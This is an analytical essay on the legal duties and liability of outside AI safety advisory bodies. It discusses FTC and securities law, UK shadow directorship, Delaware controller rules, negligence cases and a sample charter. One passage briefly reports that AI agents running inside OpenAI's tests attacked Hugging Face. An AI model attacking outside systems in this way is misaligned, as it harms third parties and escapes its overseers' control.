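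**Consumers.** Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act forbids deceptive business practices, and most states have similar laws. Anyone can complain to the FTC, as the privacy group EPIC did in *In re OpenAI* (2024), but only the FTC can enforce section 5. State attorneys general can sue under their states' laws. Florida sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in June 2026, alleging that they had ignored "internal and external safety warnings", according to the Florida Attorney General's Office. A warning from an external safety body could therefore help a state show that a company's reassurances were misleading.

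The outside body can be liable for false claims too. TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy practices, promised to recheck its clients every year. The FTC alleged that it skipped more than 1,000 of these checks between 2006 and 2013, and TRUSTe agreed to pay $200,000. An external safety body should object in writing if a developer exaggerates what the body has reviewed, particularly if the developer uses the body's name or logo.

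**Investors.** Rule 10b-5, the main US rule against securities fraud, forbids false or misleading statements of material fact in connection with the purchase or sale of securities. It applies to private companies as well as listed ones. Investors who sue under the rule must show that the company knew the statement was false or was reckless about whether it was true. Section 11 claims over a registration document do not require this proof.

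After an explosion at one of Massey Energy's coal mines killed 29 workers in 2010, investors sued the company, alleging that it had misled them about its safety record. The case settled for $265 million. A developer that told investors an outside body approved its releases could face a similar lawsuit if an unreviewed model caused a disaster and the share price fell.

Stokel-Walker reported that Anthropic became a listed company on 19 November 2026, so it now has to publish regular reports on its business and risks. Listing also makes class actions over false statements easier. Courts generally presume that the price of a widely traded share reflects public information, so thousands of investors can sue together without each proving that they read the false statement. If a $1 trillion company lost 5% of its value when the truth came out, the fall would be $50 billion. Damages would be smaller,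 because only investors who bought at the inflated price could claim, but they could still far exceed any penalty under SB 53.

These risks could also discourage developers from promising anything specific. A company's lawyers may prefer "we work with outside experts" to a sentence that names the body and its powers. An external safety body should therefore agree with the developer on the public description of its role before it starts work, while the developer still wants credit for appointing it.

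### The planned standards authority and federal commitments

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to create a joint safety organisation, provisionally called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, by early 2027. It would set practical benchmarks for the companies' existing public safety commitments, according to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026). It would also help developers test models before release, and the companies were considering whether it should assess models itself. They had approached Sriram Krishnan, a former White House AI adviser, to run it.

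Shared benchmarks could make vague promises easier to enforce. SB 53 requires developers to describe how their frameworks incorporate industry best practices. If the authority defined an adequate outside review as at least four weeks of access to the final model, and a developer promised in its framework to meet that standard, California's attorney general could check whether it had.

The authority itself would have little power over an unwilling company. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three developers were pursuing the plan without government oversight. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had proposed a body backed by the US government and compared it to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which supervises American stockbrokers. Federal law requires most brokers who deal with the public to join FINRA, and the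 Securities and Exchange Commission oversees its rules. By contrast, a developer could apparently leave the new authority or never join. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg has already rejected industry-wide coordination on safety standards.

Funding and appointments would also raise the problems that Meta's Oversight Board has faced. The authority may have some independence because three companies are harder to please than one, but the companies share an interest in standards they can all meet comfortably.

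The federal government currently adds little legal force to outside audits, since the White House accord on them is not binding. ETV Bharat reported industry concerns that the government's evaluator, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, lacks the expertise and funding to examine the most complex models. Reuters reported that some members of Congress have proposed requiring independent security audits of the most powerful models. Until such a bill passes, the FTC could act against a company that falsely claimed to have completed an audit, but not against one that admitted skipping it.

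### Whether officials will act

Critics object that this kind of enforcement depends on what officials choose to pursue, and that companies write many of the promises themselves. There is good evidence for both points.

An attorney general can decline even a prominent case. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, refused to join Elon Musk's suit over OpenAI's charitable status and in 2025 told Musk's lawyers that there was "no statutory basis for reconsideration", according to MLex's *Musk won't get do-over on California AG joining suit against OpenAI* (2025). Musk's suit failed in May 2026 because a jury decided that he had waited too long to sue. That month EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of more than 50 labour, philanthropic and civic groups, urged Bonta to revisit the restructuring agreement in light of evidence from the trial, as Economic Security Project's *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition* (2026)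 explains. The coalition, which had no power to compel him to act, also asked him to investigate a contract between OpenAI and the chip company Cerebras over possible conflicts of interest, according to an article carried by ArcaMax.

California also has financial reasons to go easy on its AI companies. The state attracted $366 billion in AI-related venture capital in 2026, about half of it linked to Anthropic and OpenAI, and the boom helped turn its budget deficit into a projected surplus (Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026)). The 2025 memorandum opens with praise for the jobs OpenAI creates, and its first commitment is to keep the company's headquarters in California.

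OpenAI's own frameworks show how a company can narrow its legal promises. In May 2026 it published a Frontier Governance Framework to comply with SB 53 and the EU code. Not For Private Gain compared it with the company's older Preparedness Framework and found it weaker in several respects:

| Subject | Preparedness Framework | Frontier Governance Framework |
|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluation | OpenAI works with third parties to test models and safeguards | OpenAI "may solicit and obtain input" |
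| Models used only inside OpenAI | Covered | Largely outside its scope |
| A model with critical capabilities | OpenAI stops further development | No such commitment |

The agents that attacked Hugging Face were running inside OpenAI's own tests, so the new framework's narrower scope may make it harder to use SB 53 against a similar failure.

Recent lawsuits are the best evidence against the objection. Bonta sued OpenAI despite California's financial interest in the company, and told a conference in September that his office was also examining Anthropic, according to TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*. In October a bipartisan group of eight states sued OpenAI over harm to ChatGPT's users. A developer cannot count on so many possible enforcers all losing interest at once.

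California's suit also suggests that a company gains less than it might expect from writing a weak framework, because the state is relying on OpenAI's wider public assurances about monitoring and secure testing. A developer that makes a strong promise on its website but leaves it out of its SB 53 framework could still face a claim that the promise deceived the public. Deleting the promise would avoid that claim, but critics could see the change and ask the company to explain it.

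So far, though, the known suits concern harm that had already happened, and none appears to be based on a developer's failure to consult an outside body. Officials may be much slower to act over a skipped review that has hurt nobody. Courts could also weaken the laws. Elon Musk's xAI has challenged another California statute, which requires developers to publish summaries of their training data, as forced speech and a taking of trade secrets. Sokhansanj notes that companies could raise the same constitutional arguments against other AI transparency laws. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

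An external safety body can make enforcement more likely by giving officials a case that is easy to prove. It should ask the developer to put the exact promise, with names and deadlines, in the framework that SB 53 covers. The body should keep a dated record of each model it received and each answer the developer was required to give it. If the developer skips a review, the body can send that record to the attorney general before the launch, while a court order could still prevent the harm.

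## Limiting the liability that advisers still face

The more an external safety body influences a developer, the more reason people have to sue it. Stockholders could blame it for a costly delay, and hospital patients could blame it for approving a model that criminals later used to attack the hospital. The body's members do not normally owe a director's duties, but they can take on some of those duties by acting like directors or by controlling the developer. They can also face claims unrelated to directorship, such as negligence.

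No court appears to have ruled on a claim of this kind against an adviser to an AI developer. The closest cases concern banks, a blood bank association and a ship that sank.

### Acting as a director without the title

Someone who acts as a director without a valid appointment is a de facto director. Delaware courts have mostly applied the term to people who took a board seat after a defective election, so an adviser who never claimed a seat faces little risk there. English courts apply it more widely, asking whether a person was part of the company's system of governance and took on a director's functions, even without realising it.

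The United Kingdom also has a rule on shadow directors, who influence a board from outside. Section 251 of the Companies Act 2006 defines a shadow director as someone whose "directions or instructions" the directors are accustomed to follow. The rule applies to companies formed under UK law, including British subsidiaries of American developers. Delaware has no equivalent statute.

Giving advice can be enough to make someone a shadow director. In *Secretary of State for Trade and Industry v Deverell* (2000), Lord Justice Morritt reasoned that advice, direction and instruction are all forms of guidance. A shadow director's influence does not have to cover all of the company's affairs, and a board can consider advice before following it and still be "accustomed to act" on it. In *Re Mea Corporation Ltd* (2006), control over how three companies spent their income and paid their suppliers was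 sufficient, so control over which models a developer releases might be too.

Section 251 exempts advice given in a professional capacity. A testing firm that measures a model's hacking ability has a good claim to this exemption, but a panel of well-known people giving opinions on a launch has a weaker one, especially since AI safety is not a licensed profession.

*Lord v Sinai Securities Ltd and others* (2004) also requires all the directors, or a consistent majority of them, to be in the habit of following the alleged shadow director. An adviser whom only the chief executive obeys would not be a shadow director.

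Directors protect their advisers from liability by making their own decisions. In the High Court case *Carey Street Investments Limited & Anor. v Grant Timothy Brown & Anor* (2023), two insolvent property companies claimed nearly £26 million from a former director and the Jersey trust company that employed him. The trust company owned both companies as a trustee, and its staff worked out each transaction before presenting it to the directors. The judge held that the trust company was neither a shadow director nor a de facto director, because the directors had considered the proposals independently and made the final decisions themselves.

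A shadow director's duties may be limited to the matters on which they give instructions. In the High Court case *Standish & Ors v The Royal Bank of Scotland Plc & Anor* (2019), a subsidiary of the bank had placed a board observer at a bowling company. Former stockholders alleged that the observer had insisted on a new chairman and had the managing director dismissed. They claimed £17.7 million for losses from a restructuring that gave the subsidiary most of the company. For the appeal, the judge assumed that the observer was a shadow director, but rejected the claim because the stockholders had not linked the alleged instructions to the restructuring.

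The law on whether shadow directors owe fiduciary duties is unsettled. In 2005 the High Court held that they usually would not, according to Maitland Chambers' *Ultraframe (UK) Ltd v Gary Fielding & Ors*. Since 2015, section 170(5) of the Companies Act has applied directors' general duties to shadow directors as far as those duties "are capable of so applying". *Standish* concerned earlier events, so it does not settle what the new wording means. Witney, in *Duties owed by shadow directors*, criticised the change because people can become shadow directors inadvertently.

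### Controlling a Delaware company

Delaware law imposes fiduciary duties on stockholders who control a company. Courts used to find that contractual rights, as well as votes, could give a stockholder control. In *Basho Technologies v. Georgetown Basho Investors* (2018), the Court of Chancery held that a minority investor had controlled a software company's fundraising. The investor had used its contractual vetoes to block other funding until the company had to accept the investor's harsh terms.

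The Delaware General Assembly's *Senate Substitute No. 1 for Senate Bill No. 21* (2025) narrowed this risk by adding a definition to section 144 of the state's corporation law. A person is now a controlling stockholder only if, together with any affiliates and associates, they meet one of three tests:

- they hold most of the votes in elections of directors, or in elections of the directors who form a board majority;
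- they have the right, by contract or otherwise, to choose and elect a majority of the board;
- they hold at least a third of the votes and have enough managerial authority to match the power of a majority stockholder.

Micheletti, Parker and Rosenello's *New Day, New Rules* (2026) explains that the amendments to Delaware's General Corporation Law were meant to make the law more predictable and limit excessive litigation. In February 2026, Delaware's Supreme Court upheld the changes to section 144 (Mondaq, *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Constitutionality of Amendments to Delaware General Corporation Law*, 2026).

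The second test has no explicit requirement to own stock, despite the word "stockholder", so a safety body with a purely contractual right to choose most of the directors might count as a controller.

A controller has narrower duties than a director, who must actively look after the company. It can usually vote as it likes or do nothing. In *Sears Hometown* (2024), Edward Lampert, who controlled the retailer, had removed two directors and changed the bylaws to stop the board from liquidating much of the business. The Court of Chancery held that a controller who uses its votes in this way must not harm the company or the other stockholders knowingly or through gross negligence. Lampert had met that standard because he acted in good faith and reasonably believed the liquidation would destroy value, though the court found a later buyout unfair.

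Section 144 now protects controllers from paying damages for carelessness, with much the same exceptions as a director's exculpation clause.

Trustees who removed directors to delay a dangerous model would be in a harder position than Lampert, because they would know the delay would cost the company money. A stockholder could call that knowing harm. The trustees could reply that a public benefit corporation exists partly to accept such costs. But section 365(b), which protects balancing decisions at these companies, refers only to directors, and no court appears to have extended it to a controller.

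A body that elects most of the board should also be careful about accepting money from the developer. A $50 million payment into its trust would be a controlling stockholder transaction, which other stockholders could challenge as unfair. Section 144 protects such a payment if a committee of at least two disinterested directors has the power to negotiate and reject it, knows the material facts and approves it in good faith and without gross negligence. A director can count as disinterested even if the safety body chose them.

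### Three bodies under these tests

Consider three safety bodies. The first has no formal power, but the developer's board has followed its advice every time. The second's only power is to veto the release of models above a stated danger level. The third elects four of the developer's seven directors.

| | UK shadow director? | Delaware controlling stockholder? | Resulting duties |
|---|---|---|---|
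| Advice always followed | Possibly, unless the advice is professional or the directors decide independently | No | In the UK, duties to the company on the matters it directs |
| Single veto | Probably not, if it only gives or refuses consent | No | Mainly those in its contract |
| Elects a board majority | Not for that reason alone | Yes | In Delaware, a controller's limited duties |

The first body's record may look worse in the UK than it is, because directors who agree with good advice 20 times in a row may have thought hard about it each time. Minutes that record the directors' questions and reasons would help the body show that it had persuaded them rather than instructed them.

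The second body tells the board what it may not do and leaves the directors to choose among the alternatives. *Standish* offers some support for treating this differently from an instruction, because the judge distinguished a board that gives in to commercial pressure from one that obeys a direction. The veto holder would be at greater risk of liability if it traded its consent for other things, such as the dismissal of an executive. In Delaware, this would resemble the investor's conduct in *Basho*, although the 2025 definition of a controller makes it much harder to treat a holder of veto rights as one.

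The third body and Anthropic's trust both meet Delaware's second test. UK law is more lenient towards an organisation in this position. A corporate body that is a member of a company and can appoint most of its directors is normally the company's parent. Under section 251, a parent does not owe directors' general duties merely because its subsidiary's board habitually follows its instructions.

An organisation that places an employee on another company's board is not automatically liable for that person's decisions there. In *Carey Street*, the High Court held that an employee who sits as a director acts for that company and not in the course of their employment, even if their employer expected them to take the seat. The employer could still be liable for its own conduct, for example if it told the employee to breach a duty.

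### Careless safety work that injures strangers

An injured person can sue a safety body for negligence without showing that it acted as a director. Section 324A of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, an influential summary of American case law, covers anyone who agrees to provide a service, paid or unpaid, that they should recognise as necessary to protect other people. If they do it carelessly and someone suffers physical harm, they can be liable in any of three situations:

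- their carelessness increased the risk;
- they had taken over a duty that their client owed to the injured person;
- the harm happened because the client or the injured person relied on them.

Suppose a safety body agrees to test whether a model can attack hospitals, skips half the tests and reports that the safeguards work. The developer relies on the report and cancels its own tests. Criminals then use the model to shut down a hospital, and a patient dies. The patient's family could rely on the third situation, but would have to prove that proper tests would have found the flaw and prevented the death. The hospital could not use section 324A to recover lost income, because that is not physical harm.

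The New Jersey Supreme Court's *Snyder v. American Association of Blood Banks* (1996) shows how influence can create a duty of care. William Snyder caught HIV from a transfusion in August 1984, before a direct test for the virus was available. The association set standards for blood banks and inspected them, but it had not handled the blood. It had declined to recommend an indirect test for signs of hepatitis B, which most people with AIDS had. A jury found the association 30% responsible, which made it liable for $405,000 of Snyder's $1.35 million in damages.

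The court upheld the verdict by six votes to one, using New Jersey's general test of fairness and policy. It found that the association was "not a mere advisory body", because it had sought responsibility for the safety of blood and had invited hospitals and patients to rely on it. State officials accepted its inspections in place of their own. The blood bank that supplied Snyder's transfusion called the association's standards "basically the Bible", and would have used the indirect test if the association had recommended it.

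The association argued that liability would discourage open scientific debate. The judges replied that they were not punishing it for taking the wrong side. Its own documents weakened its argument. In December 1982 the chairman of its committee on transfusion diseases wrote privately that AIDS was probably caused by an infection that blood could spread, but the next month he told a federal meeting that he was unconvinced. Justice Garibaldi, who dissented, would have made the association liable only for bad faith, because its work was much like a regulator's.

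A California appeals court reached the opposite result in *N.N.V. v. American Association of Blood Banks*, which concerned the same association in the same period. Reed Smith's *Bad Blood* (2000) explains that the plaintiff's main obstacle was showing that the association could have foreseen the harm. The court also found that, even if the association did owe a duty, it had not been careless. The ruling is encouraging for advisers to OpenAI and Anthropic, which are based in California, but people injured elsewhere may be able to sue in their own states.

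Britain's highest court also refused to impose a duty in *Marc Rich v Bishop Rock Marine* (1995), usually called the *Nicholas H* after the ship. Its hull cracked during a voyage. A surveyor from a classification society, a nonprofit that inspects ships and certifies their condition, first called for permanent repairs, then let the ship sail with temporary ones. It sank within days. The cargo owners recovered about $500,000 from the shipowner, whose liability was limited by law, and sued the society for the remaining $5.7 million.

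In the *Nicholas H*, four of the five judges held that it would not be fair, just and reasonable for a classification society to owe a duty of care to cargo owners. Such a duty would have disturbed the international rules that divide losses between shipowners and cargo owners, and might have made the societies more defensive. But the case was about lost cargo, and in *Perrett v Collins* (1998) the Court of Appeal held that an inspector who had certified a light aircraft did owe a duty to a passenger injured when it crashed. The *Nicholas H* therefore offers little reassurance to a safety body if a model might injure or kill people.

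In all these cases, plaintiffs complained that a safety organisation had been too lenient. Refusing to approve a model is much less likely to injure a stranger than approving it, so negligence law gives safety bodies a reason to be cautious. The developer may then suspect that a refusal protects the advisers rather than the public. A body can address that suspicion by publishing the test results behind its refusal.

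### Helping directors break their duties

In Delaware, stockholders can sue an outsider for aiding and abetting a breach of fiduciary duty. The Delaware Supreme Court set out four requirements in its 2024 *Mindbody* decision: a fiduciary relationship, a breach of the duty, the outsider's knowing participation in that breach, and damage that the breach caused. The 2025 amendments to section 144 expressly preserve these claims.

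An adviser can be required to pay damages even when the directors are not. The investment bank RBC advised Rural/Metro, an ambulance company, on its sale in 2011 while secretly seeking a role in financing the buyer. It also gave the board a misleading valuation. In *RBC Capital Markets v. Jervis* (2015), the Delaware Supreme Court upheld damages of about $76 million against the bank. The directors had breached their duty of care. An exculpation clause can protect directors from paying damages for that kind of breach, but it cannot protect their advisers.

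Later rulings made it harder to sue an outsider for staying silent. In *Mindbody*, the private equity firm Vista failed to correct errors in the seller's statement to stockholders, as its contract required it to do. The Court of Chancery held Vista liable for $1 a share, but the Supreme Court reversed. In June 2025 the Supreme Court overturned a $400 million judgment against the buyer in *Columbia Pipeline*, according to *Supreme Court Overturns $400 Million Judgment* (2025). To be liable, the buyer must know both that the seller's fiduciaries are breaking their duties and that its own conduct is wrongful, as the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *In re Columbia Pipeline Group Merger Litigation* reports. Richards, Layton & Finger's *Del. Supreme Court Clarifies Elements* (2025) adds that a right to review the seller's statement was not active participation in preparing it.

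Under these rulings, a body that reviews a developer's risk report before publication should not be liable for aiding a breach merely because it fails to correct a mistake. But both defendants were buyers bargaining against the company. Duane Morris' *Supreme Court Reverses Liability Finding Against Acquirer* (2024) explains that the conduct and knowledge required for liability depend on the outsider's role, and a trusted adviser is closer to the board than a buyer is.

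Writing a misleading document is much riskier. In January 2026, Chancellor McCormick refused to dismiss a claim against the investment bank Jefferies over a merger involving Electric Last Mile, an electric vehicle company. According to the allegations described in Ervine's *DE Chancery Addresses Aiding & Abetting Liability of Financial Advisor* (2026), Jefferies prepared presentations saying that a factory could make more than 100,000 vehicles a year and employed 400 workers. It allegedly knew from earlier work that the factory could make at most 70,000 and had sent home all but 16 workers. The claim has not gone to trial.

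An honest mistake in a safety report would not meet the knowledge requirement. A safety body would risk liability if it wrote a slide for the board saying that a model had passed every test, knowing that the model had failed three and that the directors would use the slide to mislead stockholders. It should refuse to write summaries that leave out unfavourable results, even if managers promise to explain those results in person.

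### Secrets, criticism and share dealing

**Confidentiality.** An adviser who reveals a developer's secrets can face a claim for breach of contract. If the information is a trade secret, the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act also lets a court award compensation, plus up to twice that amount if the misuse was wilful and malicious. Most breaches are likely to be accidental. For example, a researcher might study one developer's monitoring system and later use a detail from it while advising a competitor. The contract should therefore require the developer to mark what is secret.

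**Defamation.** A developer could sue over a false statement of fact that damages its reputation. American law strongly protects critics. In *Bose v. Consumers Union* (1984), a loudspeaker maker sued a product-testing magazine over a review that said the sound of instruments wandered "about the room". A trial judge found this false and awarded about $115,000. The Supreme Court sided with the magazine because Bose had not shown that the magazine knew the statement was false or seriously doubted it. A well-known AI developer would probably have to meet the same standard. California also lets people sued over public criticism have a weak lawsuit dismissed early and recover their legal fees. In England the critic normally has to prove the statement was true or rely on another defence, so a body that publishes there needs better records.

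**Inside information.** An adviser who has promised confidentiality can break Rule 10b-5 by trading on what they learn. If an adviser to Anthropic heard that the company would delay its next model, selling Anthropic shares before the announcement could be illegal, and so could tipping off a friend. Trading in other companies' shares can also be illegal. In 2024 a California jury found that Matthew Panuwat, an employee of a drug company about to be taken over, had broken the law by buying options in a similar company. He made about $107,000, and the court fined him three times that amount. Advisers should avoid trading in the developer, its main suppliers and its competitors, or put their investments under someone else's control.

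### A narrow remit and no day-to-day direction

The easiest protection is a written remit that states which models and dangers the body will review, what it will decide and what it will leave out. The remit limits what a court could find the body had undertaken to do, and the matters on which the body could count as a shadow director. Public statements have to match the remit, so a body that tests only for hacking should not announce that a model is "safe". In 1983 the blood bank association assured the public that the chance of catching AIDS from a transfusion was remote, and the New Jersey court later treated this as an invitation to rely on the association.

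A narrow remit limits a safety body's influence, because the most serious danger may lie outside that remit. A body hired to study hacking might notice that a model gives useful advice on making a biological virus. The contract can preserve some of that influence by giving the body a right to report anything it notices, while stating that it has no duty to look for problems outside its remit.

The body should also stay out of daily management. It can recommend that the board delay a release until a model fails every simulated attack on a hospital, but managers should decide which engineers work on the safeguards and how. An adviser who starts approving budgets or giving staff orders looks much more like a director. The board must also decide for itself whether to follow the advice.

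This makes the body slower. If the managers carry out a recommendation badly, the advisers may not find out until the next round of tests, and they cannot order a repair. The body also has to accept that a board that thinks for itself will sometimes reject its recommendations. A body with a binding veto gives up less, because it can withhold consent until the result is good enough, without telling anyone how to achieve it.

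### A separate entity

Advisers who personally sign a contract with a developer risk their own savings if they break it. If a nonprofit corporation or limited liability company signs instead, a claim for breach of contract normally reaches only that entity's assets. The advisers remain personally liable for their own wrongs, such as defamation or careless testing.

In the United States, the federal Volunteer Protection Act of 1997 also generally shields unpaid members of a nonprofit from liability for ordinary negligence within their role if they receive no more than $500 a year apart from expenses. It does not cover gross negligence or deliberate misconduct, and it does not protect the nonprofit itself. A developer that relied on this law would get only advisers who could afford to work for free, and they would probably have little time for the job.

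A separate entity needs accounts, managers and its own lawyers, which could easily cost a small panel more than the tests it runs. The entity's independence depends on who appoints its managers and controls its funding, as with Meta's Oversight Board. If the entity has no money, injured people will look for someone else to sue, including the advisers.

### Indemnification and advance payment of costs

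An indemnity from the developer can cover most of the liability that advisers still face. Section 145 of Delaware's corporation law covers indemnities for a company's directors, officers, employees and agents, but an independent adviser may be none of these. The contract should therefore grant the indemnity itself and extend it to the body's staff and former members.

The developer should also have to pay an adviser's legal costs as they arise, usually in return for the same promise to repay that directors give. A lawsuit can cost $3 million before a judge decides anything. An adviser who had to find that money and claim it back four years later might settle a weak claim against them or withdraw an accurate report.

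An indemnity from the developer makes the body dependent on the company it is supposed to criticise. The developer might delay payments after a hostile report, or insist on running the defence and agree to a settlement that includes a retraction. The body should choose its own lawyers, control any settlement that affects its findings, and have an independent lawyer decide disputes about payment within, say, 30 days. The developer could also deposit a few million dollars with a trustee in advance.

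The hardest claims to indemnify are those the developer itself brings against the safety body, for example over leaked secrets. Few developers will want to pay for both sides of a lawsuit, but if the indemnity excludes such claims, the developer can threaten its critics with legal bills they cannot afford. A fair compromise would make the developer pay the body's defence costs until a court finds deliberate wrongdoing by the body.

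Courts may also refuse to enforce an indemnity that covers fraud, and any indemnity is worth little if the developer goes bankrupt, which could well happen after a disaster large enough to bring many lawsuits.

### Insurance outside the developer's control

A safety body needs its own insurance in case the developer cannot or will not pay. The developer's policy for directors and officers may not cover outside advisers, and if it does, they may have to share its limit with the directors. After a major accident, the directors' legal fees could use up that limit first.

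The body's insurance policy should cover professional negligence, defamation and breach of confidence. It should not exclude harm caused by AI or claims by the developer. Many such policies pay only for claims made while the policy is in force. Since an injured person may sue years after an AI system's release, the body should buy several more years of cover when its work ends. It could pay for this from money the developer provided at the start, so the developer cannot cancel the policy after a disagreement.

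Insurance can also restrict what a body does. An insurer may charge more to cover binding decisions than advice, ask to see reports before publication or refuse to cover certain tests. It may also prefer to settle quickly rather than defend an accurate finding. A body that publishes criticism should look for a policy that requires its consent to any settlement, though this may cost more.

### Liability limits and injured strangers

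The developer and the safety body can agree to limit their liability to each other. For example, the contract could cap the body's liability to the developer at $250,000 and exclude profits lost because of a delay. Without these limits, a body that mistakenly delayed a model earning $40 million a week could face a ruinous claim after one week. Courts generally uphold such limits between businesses, but not for fraud or deliberate harm.

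A cap cannot bind a hospital patient who never signed the contract. Suppose patients sue both the developer and the body in California and win $20 million, with $12 million for medical bills and lost earnings and $8 million for pain and suffering. The jury assigns the body 5% of the blame, so its share is $1 million. The $250,000 cap does not reduce what the patients can collect, though the developer should repay the body under the indemnity.

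If the developer is bankrupt, the body could owe much more than its share. California lets victims collect all of their economic losses from any defendant that is partly responsible, but only a proportionate share of the damages for pain and suffering. The body could therefore owe all $12 million of the economic losses plus 5% of the $8 million for pain and suffering, a total of $12.4 million. A $10 million insurance policy would leave it $2.4 million short. If the body is a separate entity, that shortfall could bankrupt it, but its members would not have to pay unless they were personally at fault.

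A safety body can reduce its risk of being sued by third parties by stating in its reports that only the developer may rely on them. This weakens claims based on reliance, one of the three grounds for liability under section 324A, but it also gives the public little reason to trust the reports and the developer less reason to fear criticism in them. The body would usually do better to publish exactly what it tested, when, and with what results, and to let readers rely on that information.

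## Writing the terms and testing them on a release dispute

Google, Axon and OpenAI have appointed outside advisers and given them few written protections. One body closed within days, another broke up after the company bypassed it, and two were still giving advice after the company announced its main decision. These cases show which terms to settle first.

### Google's council

Google announced its short-lived Advanced Technology External Advisory Council in late March 2019. The eight members were to meet four times a year and publish a report on their discussions. Employees petitioned the company to remove two of them, and a third member, Alessandro Acquisti, resigned on Twitter in protest at how Google had set up the council.

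The council lacked rules on appointing and removing members. Schuett and colleagues suggest that a formation committee with enough time and expertise should make the first appointments, because a bad choice can destroy the whole body. If such a committee had chosen the members and Google had promised them fixed terms, the company could have handled complaints about two of them without dismissing the rest.

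### Axon's board and the Taser drone

Axon, which also makes police body cameras, set up its AI ethics board in 2018. The arrangement seemed to work for several years. The board advised against face recognition on body cameras, and Axon left it out. Axon also withdrew a tool for collecting data from social media, according to the Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022). The board's *First Report of the Axon AI & Policing Technology Ethics Board* (2019) called the company "fastidious" about its commitments and said it had always supplied the information the board requested.

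In 2021 Axon told the board that it planned a Taser that police could mount on a drone. The board spent over a year on the idea and designed a pilot with strict safeguards for one kind of situation, where officers might otherwise have to shoot an armed person. In May 2022 the members voted eight to four against even that pilot. The majority doubted that police departments would reliably follow the safeguards, as Friedman, Abd-Almageed and colleagues explain in *Axon's Project ION* (2023).

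On 2 June, less than three weeks after the vote, Axon announced that it would develop Taser drones to stop school shootings. A gunman had killed 21 people at a school in Uvalde, Texas, the week before. The board had never evaluated drones in schools, and Axon told board members about the plan only shortly before announcing it. The board's chair, Barry Friedman, "begged" Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, to consult the board first, according to The Markup's *Axon's ethics board resigned over Taser-armed drones* (2023).

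Nine of the twelve members announced their resignations on 6 June. (Schuett and colleagues give the figure as nine out of eleven, apparently using the board's size in 2019.) Axon paused the project at almost the same time. Smith had said days earlier that he was going ahead, as Balsamo reported in *Company halts plans for Taser drone* (2022), so something clearly changed his mind. Friedman and colleagues attribute this change to the resignations, though the wider public reaction may have contributed.

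Under its operating principles, the board was supposed to get a chance to discuss risky technologies while Axon was considering them, and again "before launching" a product. The principles set no minimum period for that discussion and did not mention public announcements. A stronger term would have barred Axon from announcing the drone until the board had studied that particular use for, say, 30 days.

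### What resignation can achieve

Axon's advisers had several advantages when they resigned. Most of them left together and issued a joint statement, and the drone was already in the news. Axon also had little to lose by pausing the project, since Friedman thought the company was at least a couple of years from having a product. An AI developer ten days from launching a finished model would have much more to lose by pausing.

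The nine members who resigned could also explain why. Their confidentiality agreements covered products in development but let them discuss anything Axon had made public, so they could criticise the drone once Axon announced it. If Axon had continued the work in secret, they could have resigned but not said why. An adviser's contract should therefore let departing members publish their reasons, subject to the same redactions as the body's other reports.

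Resignation also removes the people who might defend earlier gains. By January 2023 Smith was again trying to win public acceptance for armed drones.

In December 2025 about 50 police officers in Edmonton, Canada, began testing Axon cameras that check faces against watch lists of about 7,000 people. Friedman objected, but he no longer had a role at the company. Smith called the test "early-stage field research" and said it was not a product launch (Daily Herald's *AI-powered police body cameras, once taboo, get tested*). Even if the old board had still existed, a duty to consult it "before launching" might not have covered the test.

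Members of a safety body should therefore rarely threaten to resign, and should agree among themselves beforehand on what would justify doing so. A single member who leaves is easy to replace, but a majority resigning on the same day would make the news.

### OpenAI's commission and its well-being council

In April 2025 OpenAI appointed a temporary commission to advise on its nonprofit's charitable work. On 5 May, while the commission was still gathering views, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control of the company. The commission reported in July, and OpenAI responded with a $50 million fund for nonprofits and community groups.

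The fund was a real result, but the commission's remit centred on philanthropy, and its work ended with its report. A permanent body could have pressed OpenAI about any recommendation the company left unanswered. OpenAI should have had a duty to answer each recommendation by a set date, and the commission's members should have stayed in post to judge the answers.

OpenAI announced a second group of advisers on 14 October 2025. OpenAI's *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025) describes their role as advising the company, asking questions and helping to define healthy use of AI. Within hours, Sam Altman announced on X that ChatGPT would offer erotica to adults.

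OpenAI briefed the council on this "adult mode" in January 2026, and all eight members opposed it. They warned that users could become emotionally dependent on the chatbot and that children would get around the age check. OpenAI had already told them it would go ahead, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal report. The age check had at times mistaken about 12% of minors for adults. ChatGPT had about 100 million users under 18 each week, so that error rate could have let in up to 12 million of them.

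OpenAI postponed the feature in early March and shelved it indefinitely later that month. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) attributes the decision to resistance from advisers as well as staff and investors. But Heise's *OpenAI also buries plans for ChatGPT adult mode*, citing the Financial Times, reports that investors' criticism and resistance inside the company were decisive. Investors were alarmed partly because xAI's chatbot Grok had generated child sexual abuse material, according to Axios' *AI distances itself from adult content that once drove the tech revolution* (2026).

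The council's advice did not stop the plan in January. It may have helped employees already arguing against the feature, and the warning became public before OpenAI shelved the feature. But the public learned of the warning from a newspaper's sources, and the council could not count on that. It needed the right to be consulted before executives announced a product and to publish its own advice.

### A short charter

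The charter below is for an invented developer and a seven-member external safety body called the Panel. A lawyer would need to work on it before anyone signed it.

1. **Trigger.** The Developer will submit every model that reaches the danger levels in the attached policy. It will do so before it announces a launch date, starts a trial outside the company or releases the model.
2. **Access.** At least 30 days before launch, the Panel will receive the model with its planned safeguards, all safety test results, and private interviews with any staff it chooses.
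3. **Deadline.** The Panel will vote within 20 days of receiving full access. If it misses this deadline, the Developer may launch.
4. **Effect.** The Panel may approve the launch or require a delay of up to 30 days, with conditions. It may renew the delay once if the Developer has not met them. The Developer's directors can override the Panel only by at least the same share of votes.
5. **Duty to respond.** The directors will vote on the Panel's decision within five days and give written reasons that address each finding.
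6. **Appointment and removal.** An independent committee will choose all members for single three-year terms. It can remove a member only for misconduct or long absence.
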